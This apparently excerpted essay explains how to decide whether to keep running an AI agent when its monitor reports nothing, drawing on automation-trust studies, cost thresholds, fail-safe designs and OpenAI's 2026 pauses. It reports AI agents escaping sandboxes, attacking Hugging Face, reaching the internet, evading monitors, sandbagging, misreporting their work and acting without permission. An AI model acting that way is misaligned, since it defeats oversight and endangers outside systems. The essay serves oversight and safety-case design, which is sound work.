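Whatever the developer answers, the company's overseer must decide by Monday whether to let the agent run for another week. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and found that they often rely too heavily on an instrument when it gives no warning.

### How people treat quiet instruments

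In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already, in 1997, named two ways that people misjudge how much to rely on automation. Misuse is relying on it more than its performance justifies, and disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that works, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

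Joachim Meyer later distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, as a driver does by braking at every collision warning. Reliance means holding back when no alarm sounds, as when a driver stops watching the road because there has been no warning. When the list of alerts is empty, the company's overseer only has to decide how much to rely on it.

People usually calibrate their trust through feedback, but they get very little of it from a silent monitor. Each quiet week feels like another success, so their trust tends to grow. Trusting the company's monitor more would be a mistake, because the chance that it is dead rises from 22% to 62% over 20 quiet weeks.

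In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simple flight simulator and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system missed a fault and step in. They caught only 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the engine caught nearly all of them.

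In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without a computerised aid on a similar task. Everyone could see accurate gauges, but the aid did not flag some of the events the gauges showed. People without the aid responded to 97% of those events, while people with it responded to 59%.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked participants to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Violations may be similarly rare among the AI monitor flags that a person reviews. Planting violations among the flags measures how many reviewers miss, and may also keep reviewers alert by making violations less rare.

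Most people in these experiments were volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, but experts are affected too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted.

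Neville Moray objected to calling such lapses complacency. Someone who divides their attention sensibly among several tasks will look less often at an instrument that rarely fails, and so will miss some of its failures. This is a good reason not to blame the person who missed the alert. Telling people to be more vigilant won't achieve much either, because they would have to take the attention from something else. An organisation has to decide in advance how often someone will check the monitor, and give that person time to do it.

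### Setting the rule before the reading arrives

By Friday evening the overseer has an incentive to accept the empty list. The team has a deadline, and only a halt would need explaining. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor already had a plausible explanation for the hot drain pipe. If the company writes its rule on Monday, before anyone knows what the list will show, nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

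The rule should state which readings allow the agent to continue, how recently someone must have tested the monitor, who decides, and what happens if that person doesn't respond. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight does not happen on its own, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Those people need to understand when to act and have enough control over the system to do so.

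AI developers have adopted rules of this kind for dangerous abilities. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, which is that if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary until it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule.

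Such a rule might never take effect if a model hides capability X by underperforming on purpose. One remedy is to act as soon as the developer can no longer rule the capability out. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended its monitoring on 7 August, once it had determined that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity abilities.

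A rule can also fit badly when something unexpected happens. The company could let the overseer halt the agent at any time, but require a second person's written agreement to keep it running when the rule requires a halt. This would make it easier to depart from the rule in the safer direction.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the chance of a violation, H the cost of a violation and S the cost of a halt. Letting the agent run costs p × H on average, while a halt costs S however the agent would have behaved. The overseer should therefore stop the agent when:

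p × H > S, or equivalently p > S ÷ H

Suppose a week's halt costs the company 1 unit and a violation costs 50. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 50, or 2%.

The posteriors so far describe the past week, but the decision is about the next one. The simplest way to connect the two is to assume that an agent that committed a violation this week will do 50 units of harm if it runs next week, and that any other agent will do none. If violations instead occurred at random in 10% of weeks, a quiet week would not help predict the next. Running the agent for another week would always do 5 units of harm on average, and the company should not run it without further protection.

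| Evidence on Friday | Chance of a violation | Average cost of another week | Decision | Violation cost at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from a monitor that certainly works | 1.1% | 0.55 | Proceed | 91 |
| Silence from a monitor tested every week | 1.6% | 0.8 | Proceed | 63 |
| Silence from a monitor with a 20% chance of silent failure | 3.0% | 1.5 | Stop | 33 |
| A passed test that an unsafe agent would probably recognise | 8.4% | 4.2 | Stop | 12 |

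The second and third rows describe the same agent, monitor and empty list, and the decision changes only because someone has been testing the monitor every week.

The last column helps an overseer who can't say exactly how bad a violation would be. With the untested monitor, the overseer only has to judge whether a leak would be worse than 33 weeks of halted work. If it clearly would be, the agent should stop.

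For very large harms, no monitor like the company's is good enough. If a violation caused 10,000 units of harm, the threshold would be 0.01%. With a 10% prior, the monitor could miss the violation in no more than 0.09% of the weeks when one occurred. The overseer would have to make the violation less likely or less harmful, for example by removing the agent's access.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the overseer counts. Suppose the company would bear only 10 of the 50 units and its customers the other 40. If the company counted only its own losses, it would use a threshold of 10% and let the agent run after only the easily recognised test. An outside overseer should therefore count all 50. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi applies a similar argument to damage from AI training. He would accept some expected damage if the developer could easily pay for it and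 did, but he considers potentially unbounded damage a different situation.

### What a check of the monitor is worth

The overseer can gather more evidence before deciding whether to halt the agent or let it continue. Suppose someone can check immediately and with certainty whether the monitor has been working. Without that check, the overseer halts the agent and loses 1 unit.

With the check, there is a 78.4% chance of finding that the monitor works. The chance of a violation is then 1.1%, so the agent continues at an average cost of 0.55. There is a 21.6% chance of finding that the monitor is dead. The chance of a violation then goes back to 10%, and the overseer halts at a cost of 1. The expected loss is:

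0.784 × 0.55 + 0.216 × 1 = 0.65

The check reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.65, so it is worth up to 0.35 units, or about two and a half days of halted work. Planting a fake violation on Friday evening might take an hour. If the company can also repair a dead monitor and rerun it on the saved log, the expected loss falls to 0.56.

A check has no value unless its result could change the decision. Suppose the test reveals only half of the faults that could have silenced the monitor. After a pass, the chance of a violation would be 2.2%, which is still above the threshold, so the overseer would stop the agent whether the monitor passed or failed. The test could change the decision here only if it revealed more than 59% of the faults.

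A check can be worth doing even when the overseer would proceed without it. If the monitor is tested weekly, a perfect check on Friday would reduce the expected loss from 0.79 to 0.57, because it might expose a fault that has arisen since the last test. For the passed safety test, confirming that the grading software worked would barely help, because the main doubt is whether the agent recognised the test.

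### Making loss of the signal stop the agent

A fail-safe default is a rule or design that puts a system in the safer state when a trustworthy signal is lost. For example, some industrial safety circuits trip when their current stops.

The company could apply the same principle with two rules. The first treats a missing signal as an alarm, so the agent stops if the monitor's hourly status line doesn't arrive. Under the second, permission to run expires every day unless someone renews it, so the agent also stops if everyone forgets about it. They can renew it only if a planted violation has reached a person within the past 24 hours.

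Suppose three-quarters of the monitor's silent failures would also interrupt the status line. Under the first rule, those failures would lead to visible stops. The chance of a violation in the remaining quiet weeks would then fall from 3.0% to 1.7%, which is low enough to proceed.

OpenAI built a system of this kind in November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a central service that gives every research job an identification number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitor stops a job, Control Room refuses its later requests, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room is unavailable, every request is refused. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers change the code of individual jobs too often to keep a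 critical safeguard there.

This design also removes a reason for an agent to attack the system. An agent that disabled Control Room would cut off its own access to the model, whereas disabling a monitor helps an agent misbehave if it can keep running afterwards. An agent could still gain by avoiding Control Room, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside it. According to the same article, refusal by default initially covered only research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days.

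If a working monitor misses the violation, it never sends Control Room a request to stop the job, so neither the 35-second limit nor the refusal rule helps. A stalled monitor would not send a request either, so each monitor needs its own loss-of-signal rule.

OpenAI also has a default for unresolved alerts. It expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the staff assumed that the pressure spike was a fault. But the activity can continue during those 30 minutes. If halting for a week is a loss of 1 unit, halting for half an hour is a loss of about 0.003. Pausing the agent at once would be worthwhile for the company if the chance of a violation in that half hour were more than about 1 in 17,000.

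Stopping immediately is not always safer. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disengaged when it lost reliable airspeed readings, and a surprised crew had to fly the aircraft by hand. An agent halted halfway through moving a database could leave customers' records in two incomplete copies. The company should decide in advance where the agent can stop safely, and perhaps let it finish the current step while blocking everything else.

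### The cost of needless stops

Cautious rules produce many needless stops, which is the obvious objection to them. With the untested monitor, the agent would have done nothing wrong in 97 of every 100 quiet weeks in which the overseer halted it. But at a 2% threshold, the rule minimises the expected loss even if as many as 49 out of 50 halts are needless.

If a monitor keeps stopping people's work, they may raise the alarm threshold, approve every request without reading it, or run the agent on a server that the monitor doesn't cover. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms made people slower to respond to alarms and less willing to assume that all was well when no alarm sounded. A flood of alarms can also hide the important one, as it did at Three Mile Island. A rule that leads staff to bypass the monitor could therefore leave the company less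 safe than a more lenient rule that they follow.

Engineers accept the objection and try to make needless stops rarer and cheaper. They use voting rules such as two out of three, and they investigate each needless stop as a fault in the protection system so that the same cause doesn't recur. Operators sometimes need to bypass a protection system for maintenance, so engineers also provide an official way to do it. Good practice requires someone to authorise the bypass, record it, limit how long it lasts and put another protection in place meanwhile. An unofficial bypass, like the switch at Buncefield left without its padlock, has none of these safeguards.

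The company's cheapest option is to test the monitor every week. This would cost much less than halting the agent after every quiet week, and would make those halts unnecessary. Pauses should also be short by default. A ten-minute pause to examine an alert gives staff much less reason to look for a way around the monitor than losing a week would.

Good monitoring also costs money to run. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. That expense is much easier to justify for an agent that could break into other companies' systems than for one that only tidies up draft documents.

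### Options between running and stopping

The overseer can also restrict the agent. If 80% of the risk comes from violations that need confidential files, as before, removing access to them after a quiet week with the untested monitor would lower the chance of a violation from 3.0% to 0.6%. The expected loss from another week would then be 0.3 units, plus the value of the work the agent could no longer do. Restricting the agent is better than halting it if the lost work is worth less than 0.7 units.

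A restriction needs to withstand repeated attempts to get around it. OpenAI reports that a model it built for very long tasks often kept trying when it reached the limits of its environment, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside them, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts.

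Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a violation, not its probability. The company might hold every outgoing file for two days before sending it. If staff intercepted enough leaks in that time to reduce the average harm from a violation from 50 units to 10, the threshold would rise from 2% to 10%. The agent could then continue even with the untested monitor. The delay helps only if someone examines the held files, and it doesn't help with harm that happens entirely inside the company.

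A monitor can also pause one session without stopping the rest. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user, who could continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. However, the user wants the work finished and may be too quick to call an alarm false. Someone with no stake in the task should decide whether a serious alert is false.

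Slower release applies the same idea to a whole model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

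This order makes sense if each stage provides good evidence about the next. But alignment is the hardest of these protections to check, and OpenAI's plan relies on it more as the number of people exposed to a mistake grows, so reviews should become stricter at each stage. A long trial among employees with few alerts should count as weak evidence unless someone regularly planted violations to test the monitoring.

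### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Fairly quickly, it restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the affected work job by job.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. These checks were useful conditions for resuming training because a bad result could have prolonged the pause, although OpenAI did not publish the standard the models had to meet.

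OpenAI expanded its monitoring during this period and, according to Business Today, tested it by replaying the July attack. The new safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours earlier than the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. This suggests that the team would have had enough time to intervene. But OpenAI knew about the attack when it built the system, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different one.

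On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged it within minutes, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition includes no specific test or pass mark, and OpenAI, which wants to resume training, judges whether it has been met.

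Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes what OpenAI did during the pause. Teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted network access further and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

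According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI said the exercise turned up no easy way for agents to get online while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. This is better evidence than a search that found nothing, because the agents had shown they could find real flaws. But it doesn't rule out a route that takes effort to exploit, and a more capable model might find one that these agents missed.

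Outsiders had even less information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Until someone does, an overseer should treat the fixes as the developer's unverified claim. Retrying the old exploits would be a simple check.

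OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal alignment tests. thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. This was an easier decision than the one the company's overseer faces, because OpenAI had a bad result to act on. It shows that the company will sometimes act on a bad test result, but not how it responds when monitoring finds no problem.

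OpenAI's leaders called for shared rules across the industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep cautious developers from losing ground to less cautious ones, but it left open who would enforce them.

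OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which makes the trigger hard to verify. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot confirm them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering the rule. For this reason, OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations.

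### What a safety case is

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also requires the argument to be structured and defensible. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, or similar arguments, to decide whether a system may operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

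Bloomfield and Rushby divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. This makes the case easier to challenge, because its writers have to state what each test is supposed to show. With only a list of passed tests, readers would have to guess why the tests matter.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. By November, the company required an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent.

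OpenAI's guidelines include several measures that an overseer would want. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training has to stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run.

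### Entering an unverifiable signal in a safety case

"The monitor found no violations" is a poor entry in a safety case because it leaves out what a reader needs to judge how strong that evidence is. A better entry separates the monitor's reading from the claim it supports and states what the overseer is taking on trust. It can also label each link in the oversight claim as supported, unsupported or assumed, as Li and colleagues proposed.

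| Part of the entry | The company's week |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent committed no serious violation |
| Reading | The list of alerts was empty on Friday evening |
| Supported | The monitor catches 90% of violations like those in its trials |
| Assumed | The log was complete, and real violations resemble those in the trials |
| Unsupported | The monitor and its alert channel worked all week (20% chance that they did not) |
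| Weight | A likelihood ratio of 3.6, which lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to 3.0% |
| What would overturn it | A planted violation that raises no alert, or actions missing from the monitor's count |
| Expiry | Next Friday, or any change to the agent, the monitor or the log |
| If the signal is lost | The agent finishes its current step and stops |

The overseer should then repeat the calculation without this entry to see how much the case depends on it. Suppose the company has cut off access to confidential files. With the empty list, the chance of a violation is 0.6%, and the agent can continue. If the list is removed, the chance rises to 2%, and another week would cost as much as a halt even before counting the lost work. The case therefore depends on the monitor, so the company needs to show that it was working.

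Bloomfield and Rushby say that when designers can provide only weak assurance for one component, another component generally has to compensate. Their example is a guard, a simpler mechanism that checks the system as it runs and that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The rule that raises an alert when unusual amounts of data leave the company's network could serve as a guard, but a second language model whose reliability is just as uncertain could not.

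A safety case can also fail because nobody thought of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that overlooked or underestimated a hazard. thezvi similarly doubts that completing every item in OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. For the company, a blocked attempt would be a good reason to raise the 10% prior before the next quiet week.
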